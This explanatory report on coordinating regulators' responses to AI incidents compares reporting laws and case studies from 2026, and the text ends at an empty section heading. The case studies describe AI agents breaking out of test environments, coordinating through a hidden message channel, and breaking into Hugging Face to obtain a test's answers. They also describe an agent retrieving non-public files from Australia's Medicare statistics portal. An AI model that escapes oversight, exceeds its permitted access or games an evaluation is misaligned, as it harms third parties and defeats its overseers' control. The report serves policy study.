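# Coordinating regulators' responses to AI developers' safety incidents across jurisdictions

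## Why one AI incident can involve several regulators

A safety incident at an AI company rarely concerns only one regulator. The company has its headquarters in one country, the computers its system damages may be in another, and its customers live almost everywhere. Authorities in each of those places have some claim to act, under laws written for different purposes and often long before current AI existed. No higher authority divides the work among them, but they can agree beforehand who will do what and how fast, much as health ministries have done for epidemics and nuclear regulators for reactor accidents.

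### Developers, incidents and near misses

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as those that can write software or operate a computer for their user. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of September 2025 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law places heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is crude because computing power is only a proxy for capability, and a company just below it doesn't have to report to California under this law.

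A safety incident is an event in which an AI system escapes its developer's control, or in which the system or the way people developed or ran it causes serious harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. No law uses quite these words. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that drafts common policy standards, uses "AI incident" when harm has happened and "AI hazard" when it might, as its article *Name it to tame it* explains.

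Statutes tend to define incidents more narrowly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several and finds that the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already occurred. California's "critical safety incident" also mostly requires harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, and does so outside tests meant to provoke such deception. New York has adopted California's definition. If a model escapes control but harms nobody, that is therefore a safety incident in the sense above and a hazard in the OECD's terms, but California requires the developer to report it only if it involved deception of that kind.

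### Who may act

Governments have put the offices that enforce AI-specific laws in different parts of government. The EU's AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which alone supervises general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, also gives the Office sole charge of most systems built on such a model when the same corporate group made both. National authorities still supervise most other systems. California sends reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters. New York created an office inside its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster on the state's AI safety statute.

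Other bodies can act without any AI-specific law. Cyber agencies help victims of computer intrusions, whether the intruder was a person or an AI system. Data protection authorities act when someone unlawfully obtains or exposes personal information, and consumer protection authorities act when a company misleads its customers, for example about a product's safety. In the United States, the attorneys general, who are the states' chief legal officers, can bring both kinds of case. *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (Dempsey, 2026) reports that fifteen of them pointed to consumer protection and data-privacy statutes when they wrote to one developer about an incident in August 2026.

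Suppose a company in San Francisco is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. The agent breaks out of its test environment and copies personal records from a payroll firm in Dublin. The model behind the agent already answers questions for paying customers in a hundred countries.

California's attorney general can ask whether the developer misled Californians about its safeguards. The state's Office of Emergency Services may not receive a report, because the agent injured nobody. Ireland's cyber agency has to deal with the intrusion, and its data protection authority with the data breach. Data protection authorities in other countries where the payroll firm's clients employ people may also have to deal with the breach. The EU's AI Office supervises the model because the developer sells it in the EU. Residents of the remaining countries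 use the same model, with whatever flaw let it escape, so the incident also concerns their consumer authorities.

One incident can fall under several laws because each law applies on the basis of different facts. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act imposes a duty to report on providers of high-risk systems (those in sensitive uses that the Act lists) on the Union market, wherever the provider is. New York's law will apply from January 2027 to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as quoted in the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and any one of the three is enough. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.

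### Four costs of acting separately

It can make sense for several regulators to respond to one incident, because a privacy breach and an unsafe model call for different expertise. But when they don't coordinate, some never hear of the incident, and those that do duplicate each other's investigations and may issue conflicting orders or wait for one another to act.

A regulator cannot respond to an incident it has not been told about. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes companies that decide for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, adds that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the firms that their agents had breached, although several jurisdictions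 already had reporting duties. A report made to one regulator may also not reach others. SB 53 allows California's officials to pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but does not list foreign regulators. Regulators elsewhere cannot count on receiving their own reports either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 27 operative provisions on reporting serious incidents across the twenty jurisdictions, with time limits too dissimilar to compare.

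Regulators that do learn of an incident may make conflicting demands. In the Dublin case, a prosecutor would want the developer to keep every log and file, including the copied payroll records, while a data protection authority might order it to delete those records at once. Each order makes sense under its own law, but the developer cannot obey both. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues more generally that organisations planning alone may each perfect their own response and still end up with incompatible protocols. Regulators' demands probably differ in strictness more often than they conflict outright. When governments acted one by one against the chatbot Grok over sexualised images of real people, its developer disabled the function only where it was illegal and left it available elsewhere, according to *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI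 Looks Like*, an essay in the law and policy journal Just Security.

Separate investigations duplicate work because each authority demands the same logs, questions the same engineers and looks for experts in the same small pool. Dempsey reports that Alabama and California each served a subpoena on the same developer within two months of the fifteen states' letter. Penalties can also accumulate. The preamble to the EU's July 2026 regulation states that, where the AI Act overlaps with the Union's law on online platforms, authorities should take account of fines that others have imposed in final decisions for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate.

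Some repetition is useful, though. Wei and Heim cite research on collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States, where one central system received most of the reports. Air traffic staff still supplied 7% of the reports in the database, and added information to a further 7% that had also come from other sources. Several reports of one event are worth having, but separate inquiries into it waste effort when their staff do not talk to each other.

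Regulators may also each wait for another to act first, while the model stays in use. A regulator that suspends a popular model on its own angers users, risks losing in court and may drive the developer to a friendlier jurisdiction, while everybody shares the safety benefit. Mengesha compares this to experimental games about climate change, in which players must together contribute enough money to avert a disaster. When players are unsure where the threshold for disaster lies, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate.

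The experimental results may not apply to regulators, and the Grok affair is evidence against hesitation, since major jurisdictions responded within days. But Just Security calls it an easy case because the material included images of children, and no country protects such images. Regulators seem more likely to hesitate when the harm is disputable or has not happened yet, as in most near misses.

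### Coordination and harmonisation

Coordination means that regulators keep their own laws and agree on how to use their powers together, whereas harmonisation means that every jurisdiction adopts the same law.

New York's changes to its AI statute at least partly harmonise it with California's. Morrison Foerster notes that New York now shares California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. The OECD's definitions support coordination by giving regulators common reference points, but *Name it to tame it* states that each jurisdiction still decides which incidents and hazards it will address. Just Security proposes a more binding arrangement, in which a regulator that finds a serious harm notifies its counterparts abroad, who must then respond, but only within their "domestic capabilities".

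Harmonisation removes some conflicts, because regulators who apply the same definition have fewer things to disagree about, but it is slow. According to Just Security, broad multilateral conventions take years and sometimes decades to negotiate, ratify and implement. Developers would release several generations of models in that time. Several regulators can also be involved under a single law. The AI Act applies throughout the EU, for example, but the AI Office has exclusive supervision of some systems. A national authority may ask the Office to take measures against one of these systems, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it intends to act.

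Coordination is quicker to arrange but weaker in one respect, because it gives regulators no new legal powers. A regulator that cannot legally suspend a model still cannot do so after agreeing to a plan that calls for it. It can promise only what its law already permits, perhaps a public warning or a prompt call to a colleague abroad who can do more. Mengesha's case for coordinating anyway is that, where strong common institutions are missing, an arrangement should be judged by whether it improves on uncoordinated responses and need not guarantee success.

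### What regulators can settle beforehand

A graded response is the simplest thing for regulators to agree on. They set a scale of actions, from recording a report to suspending a model, and write a response table that matches each action to a class of incident and gives it a time limit. When an incident happens, they still have to decide which class it belongs to, but they have already settled most of the argument about what to do. Nuclear regulators share a vocabulary of this kind, which Mengesha credits with letting different bodies interpret an event quickly, without renegotiating terms during a crisis.

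Nobody can force a sovereign regulator to follow the table, but regulators might follow it as a convention, each because it expects the others to. Drivers keep to one side of the road largely for this reason, and would continue to even with few police around.

Such expectations require the table to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The incident itself must also be common knowledge. If a developer writes privately to five regulators, all five know what happened, but none knows that the other four do, so each may still hold back. One notice that names all five recipients removes much of this doubt. The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on outbreaks, work partly in this way, since they require countries to send an alert within a fixed time.

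All of this depends on facts that the developer supplies and may misreport. Misreporting means knowingly hiding an incident, reporting it late, or understating its seriousness. Honest errors are also common. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a developer may see its model help someone towards a weapon, or learn that a thief has copied the model, without seeing the harm that follows outside its own systems. Late discovery is common too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

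Regulators may be unable to tell whether a developer reported an incident late through carelessness or by design. California prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, but regulators can enforce the ban only if somebody detects the falsehood. A false statement can do more harm when regulators have agreed in advance how to respond to each class of incident. If the developer's account puts an incident in too low a class, every regulator following the agreement will promptly respond too weakly, whereas regulators acting separately might have made different mistakes. This raises two questions: what can regulators agree on before an incident, and would that agreement still work if a developer didn't tell the truth?

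## How regulators responded to the incidents of 2026

Six cases from 2026 show how governments respond to AI incidents when they have no prior agreement. In the first, a chatbot made harmful images for anyone who asked. In the other five, AI agents broke into or misused other organisations' computers during training or testing. Some authorities acted within days, but one government heard nothing for almost three months.

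### Sexualised images from Grok

In December 2025 Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. Users uploaded a photograph and asked Grok to undress the person in it. Output reached thousands of images an hour, and some showed minors. Regulators didn't have to wait for a report from xAI, because anyone could see what the tool did.

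Governments responded in different ways, according to Just Security. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act. French authorities widened an existing inquiry and raided X's Paris offices. India demanded compliance reports, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action. The European Commission ordered X to preserve internal documents about Grok. In the United States, California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter, and senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

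An essay in Just Security calls the global response a failure because Indonesia's ban had no force in other countries. The essay gives no count of images before and after the bans, so it is hard to judge how much harm the bans prevented. National bans stop residents from making the images, but a user abroad can still upload an Indonesian's photograph to make them.

### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

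Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems stored results and left answers for later agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Some also tried to get around their restrictions. Four cybersecurity researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, reconstructed the episode.

The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that the researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, cites the same researchers for about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names. The counts may come from different versions of the data. Simon notes that the agents chose these names themselves, so the number of separate agents is uncertain.

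Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report and that officials were examining it, according to ABC Color. He declined to say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the episode before or after the researchers exposed it. The Commission had confirmed on 1 September that it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers.

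### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had run the test with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

The first warning signs appeared in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents that should have been working separately to 12 May, and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. One internal team noticed such activity late that month. But the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, did not know about the agents' message board or understand the messages. Staff repaired the systems and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were in contact again, and between 10 and 13 July they gained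 wide access to Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring flagged a problem on 19 July, and its staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day. The company made its own announcement on 21 July, eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, it might have alerted a regulator about six weeks before the break-in, provided its staff had recognised the May events as worth reporting. The company's own account suggests that they would not have.

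The facts also came out gradually. OpenAI (2026) published a first account on 21 July, and a week later added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the same incident. By 25 September the company had notified dozens of third parties about other harmful or unexpected activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. OpenAI also said that it had first treated the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security problem, and only later as one of model behaviour. A regulator that settled its response in July would have based it on a much smaller incident than the one known in September.

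Two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out the main outside investigation at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days on site and that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the hidden message channel between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI chose those dates, which leave out the signs in May and June. Simon reports that about 700 of the agents took part in the intrusion, and that the investigators warned their automated tools might overstate how well the agents coordinated.

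Officials had unequal access to information about the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic each briefed the European Commission privately before making their incidents public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported on 23 July that the FBI had declined to comment. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter whose footnotes cite only OpenAI's website and press articles (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 10 September, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026).

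### Anthropic, Google and the Commission's follow-up

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The cause was different from that in OpenAI's case. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test, which gave Claude real internet access instead of only a simulation.

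Google's Gemini also hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. By 24 September, the *Cyprus Mail* was listing Google and Meta among the developers that had disclosed such incidents.

The timing of these events limited what the European Commission could do. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and by then OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed their incidents. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information. KultureGeek reports that each received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. Officials wanted to know how many incidents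 there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments.

Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. But in early December a Commission spokesperson disputed that an investigation had been opened, telling Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The spokesperson is probably right, since that account is later and first-hand. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, at least four months after the private briefings. They did not mention Google, although Gemini had broken into as many companies as Claude.

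### The Medicare statistics portal

The breach in Australia happened before the one at Hugging Face but came to light much later. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives an exact timeline in Australian time, based on emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

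OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August (11 August in California), after a review of billions of training and test runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's cyber team found the email the following afternoon, in a daily check of the inbox, and began testing the claim after the weekend. On 15 September it confirmed the weakness and alerted the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

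By these dates, OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The cyber agency learned of it five days later, for a total of 88 days. A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the 29-day delay.

Services Australia staff handled the email much as they might have handled any tip-off. It stated that an OpenAI model had got into the server and read internal files, but its subject was a vulnerability, and it arrived in an inbox for vulnerability reports. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. The government received no formal notice until about a week after the meeting.

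Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Information Age reported that he set up a taskforce and complained to Altman about the delay. The Cyprus Mail noted that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Marles called the impact relatively minor because the portal held only aggregate statistics, and described the agent's contact with three other public websites as entirely normal. The documents released in November suggest that its contact with one of them was not entirely normal. They record that the agent had first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

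OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Fischer and Presta note that it admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches (*Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

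On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by the prime minister's department and several other agencies. It published the recommendations but not the findings. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the government was only advised to "consider" it, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). He also promised an AI safety regulator and a bill in 2027.

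No police investigation followed. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article also reported that the agent had broken no current law. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who studies existential risk, told the Cyprus Mail that governments should consider enforcing their existing laws against computer intrusion before they write new ones.

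### Who learned what, and what they did

The table covers responses up to early December 2026.

| Authority | Incident | How it learned | What it did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Grok images | Public from December 2025 | Banned Grok | Just Security |
| United Kingdom | Grok images | Public from December 2025 | Ofcom opened an investigation | Just Security |
| European Commission | Grok images | Public from December 2025 | Ordered X to preserve documents | Just Security |
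| European Commission | DseWiki | Incident report from OpenAI, date undisclosed | Examined the report | ABC Color |
| European Commission | Hugging Face and Anthropic's three incidents | Private briefings in July, before each company went public | Requested information in October; planned formal proceedings for December or January | Reuters, Bloomberg |
| US federal bodies | Hugging Face | OpenAI's website and the press, in the case of the House subcommittee | FBI declined to comment (23 July); House subcommittee leaders sought a briefing (31 July); Senator Hawley opened an inquiry (10 September) | Combs, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, Kapko |
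| US states | Grok images | Public from December 2025 | California sent a cease-and-desist letter | Just Security |
| US states | An incident at one developer | Not stated | Fifteen attorneys general wrote in August; Alabama and California then issued subpoenas | Dempsey |
| Australia | Medicare portal | Email to a public inbox on 10 September; cyber agency alerted on 15 September | Set up a taskforce and a review; accepted 18 recommendations; planned a bill for 2027 | Information Age, Reuters |

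Regulators could judge Grok for themselves because its harmful output was public. In the other cases, governments mostly depended on what developers or outsiders chose to tell them. Four researchers documented the wiki episode, a newspaper's question led to the disclosure of the Gemini intrusions, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records. Training and testing happen inside companies, and even the victims of an intrusion may fail to notice it, as Services Australia did.

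OpenAI also treated two governments differently. It briefed the Commission before its July announcement, but told Australia through a public inbox four weeks after recording the breach. This may be because the EU already had a reporting duty, with enforcement days away, while notifying Australia was voluntary. The incidents also differed, since Hugging Face had already announced its intrusion, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. The Commission also had an office that supervised such models, so OpenAI knew whom to contact. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

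Malaysia and Indonesia banned a product over images, while none of the responses to intrusions listed in the table suspended a model. Bans would have been less useful against the intrusions. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and had already deactivated, so no country could have protected anyone by blocking it. In the Medicare case, the stolen data were not personal, and a ban on ChatGPT would have punished millions of users for something that happened in a test. Politics may also have mattered. Bloomberg notes that formal EU proceedings could raise tensions with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of targeting American companies.

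The record is also incomplete, which probably makes the developers look better than they should. It contains only incidents that somebody made public, and OpenAI generally withholds the names of the organisations it notifies. MeriTalk, citing the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the activity of OpenAI's agents affected the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Organisations that receive such a notice may not disclose it, so other governments may have responded in private. Regulators may also have shared information confidentially, which a table built from public sources would miss.

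After OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, the news took nine days to travel within the Australian government to the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute. A notice passed between countries could stall in the same way if it went to an office whose staff did not know what it was or whom to tell next.

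## List what each regulator is told and what it may do

Regulators can promise only what their laws already allow, so they have to start by listing which events developers must report, to whom and how soon, and what each recipient may do next. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests AI models for the government but cannot order a company to do anything.

The table shows the law as of early December 2026. "None" means that AI-specific law contains no such duty or power, and a dash marks an unconfirmed point. The European entries follow Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act. The deadlines in the American states come from Fischer and Presta. Most entries for Britain, Australia and South Korea come from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which covers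 rules adopted by 30 July 2026.

| Law or regulator | Reportable event | Notification deadline | Recipient | Investigative powers | Strongest measure | Maximum fine | Sharing confidential reports abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code of Practice | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Demand documents and information; test the model, with access to source code | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
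| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Same definition | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority where the incident occurred; AI Office for the systems it supervises | Documentation and training data; source code as a last resort | Prohibit, withdraw or recall the system | €15 million or 3% for systems under the AI Office; member states set other penalties | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
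| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general's subpoenas | Lawsuit by the attorney general | $1 million per violation | Foreign regulators not among the permitted recipients |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (both from January 2027) | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | New York: office in the Department of Financial Services; Illinois: — | — | New York: lawsuit by the attorney general; Illinois: — | New York: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; Illinois: — | — |
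| US consumer protection law | None | None | None | Subpoenas | Lawsuit | Varies by state | — |
| US federal government | None; voluntary access to top models up to 30 days before release | None | Federal government | None under the voluntary framework | Export controls | None for failing to report | — |
| United Kingdom | None binding | None | AI Security Institute, by agreement | Tests of models that developers submit | None | None | No compulsory reports to share |
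| Australia | None binding | None | None | None | None | None | No compulsory reports to share |
| China | Illegal content on a public generative AI service | Promptly, with no fixed period | Competent authorities | Inspections; explanations of training data and algorithms | Suspension of the service | Set by other laws | Companies need official approval |
| South Korea | Financial companies only, under voluntary guidelines: an AI incident that could become systemic | Immediately | Financial supervisor | — | Orders to correct breaches of the AI Framework Act | 30 million won under that Act; none for failing to report | — |

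The table leaves out general laws on data protection, computer intrusion and online safety, which give many of these governments further powers when an incident falls under them. Britain's investigation of Grok, for example, is based on its online safety law.

### The European Union

The duty that matters most for the incidents of 2026 is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The mapping counts the duty as incomplete because the Act sets no deadline in days.

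The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) supplies the missing time limits in its safety and security commitments. A developer that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and fifteen to report serious harm to health, property or the environment or a violation of fundamental rights (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The Code also allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Signatories then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, 2025). They must keep the reports for at least five years (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

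OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed the Code, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Code's deadlines bind only its signatories, and the July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to extend a code to every provider. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

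Once the AI Office learns of an incident, it can escalate through Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. It may demand documents and answers. If these are insufficient, it may test the model itself or send independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It may then ask the provider to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover. According to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted in The Next Web, refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can each bring a fine on its own.

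Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only talk to developers informally before its enforcement powers began in August. It had needed months to persuade Anthropic to share its Mythos model. In late August it sent two sets of formal requests, one on safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and the other on copyright and training data, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq. None of the three articles sets a deadline for the Office's own next step, so other regulators cannot yet tell how quickly it would restrict a dangerous model.

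Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, and the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. The provider may send an incomplete first report, but it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before it has told the authorities. These rules are close to what an agreed response table would need. They may see little use for a while because the July amendment postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

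The EU's system for sharing incident reports also has a gap. A provider whose high-risk system falls under the AI Office reports to the Office, which must pass the information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. The clause requiring this doesn't mention the member state where the harm occurred. If an American developer has its representative in Ireland and its system injures somebody in Portugal, the clause requires the Office to tell Ireland but not Portugal.

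### The United States

California's SB 53, already in force, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. From January, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. State penalties are small compared with European ones. California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, and only from a large frontier developer. SB 53 does not let California suspend a model.

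State attorneys general have been more active under older laws. In August, fifteen of them asked OpenAI to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face incident. Dempsey points out that California's later subpoena covered "incidents", in the plural. Consumer protection law does not require developers to report anything, so these officials can act only after an incident becomes public. But it lets them compel documents, which the British and Australian AI institutes cannot do.

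No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report a breakout. The main computer-crime statute is also a poor fit, because it requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and when an AI agent acts by itself there is no obvious person to charge. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, but the accord is only a pledge.

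The US government has taken one of the most forceful steps of any government on this list. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", published in Lawfare in October 2026, describes the result as licensing in practice.

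Export controls can remove a model from use, but no public rule specifies which kinds of incident would trigger them, so foreign regulators would find it hard to plan around this power. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### Britain, Australia, China and South Korea

Britain has no AI-specific statute. Its AI Security Institute tests the models that developers choose to submit. According to a survey of AI regulation on Mondaq, Anthropic recently chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, a first for a major model. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for an AI law, an independent oversight body and a statutory basis for the Institute. The Institute learns of some incidents directly because they happen in its own tests. In July it disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation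 runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, so a government body can also be the one that should report an incident.

Australia's only relevant text for developers is guidance without legal force, so any duty to report has to wait for the promised bill.

Wei and Heim found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* require a provider that finds illegal content to stop it and report it promptly to the authorities, who can order the service suspended. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so an agent's escape during an internal test would probably not have to be reported unless another law, such as one on network security, required it.

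South Korea's AI Framework Act and a 2026 decree bind developers above a computing threshold, but neither creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. The only such duty is in guidelines for the financial sector, under which financial companies should report an AI incident that is or may become systemic, with no penalty if they don't. The guidelines go further than European law in one respect, since a well-founded worry is enough to trigger a report. In the summer, the government was consulting on a notice for high-performance models that might fill part of the reporting gap.

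### Countries with no duty to report

None of the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping hosts a frontier developer. Eight have no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany rely on EU law, so half the sample has no rule of its own. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample is currently bound by a reporting duty.

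Existing reporting duties are often hard to enforce. Of the 27 provisions the researchers found, 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are European, and the third concerns generative AI in Brazil's courts. These totals cover only duties that arise after serious harm, so they exclude rules that apply only to near misses. The researchers also looked for a binding duty to report near misses and found none.

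Several governments route reports of AI incidents through channels they built for other purposes. India's cyber agency expects notice within six hours, and its list of notifiable events includes AI-assisted exploitation. That deadline is much shorter than any AI-specific one, and the office already exists. But these channels keep their original triggers, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported, however dangerous it was.

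### Breakouts that fall below the threshold

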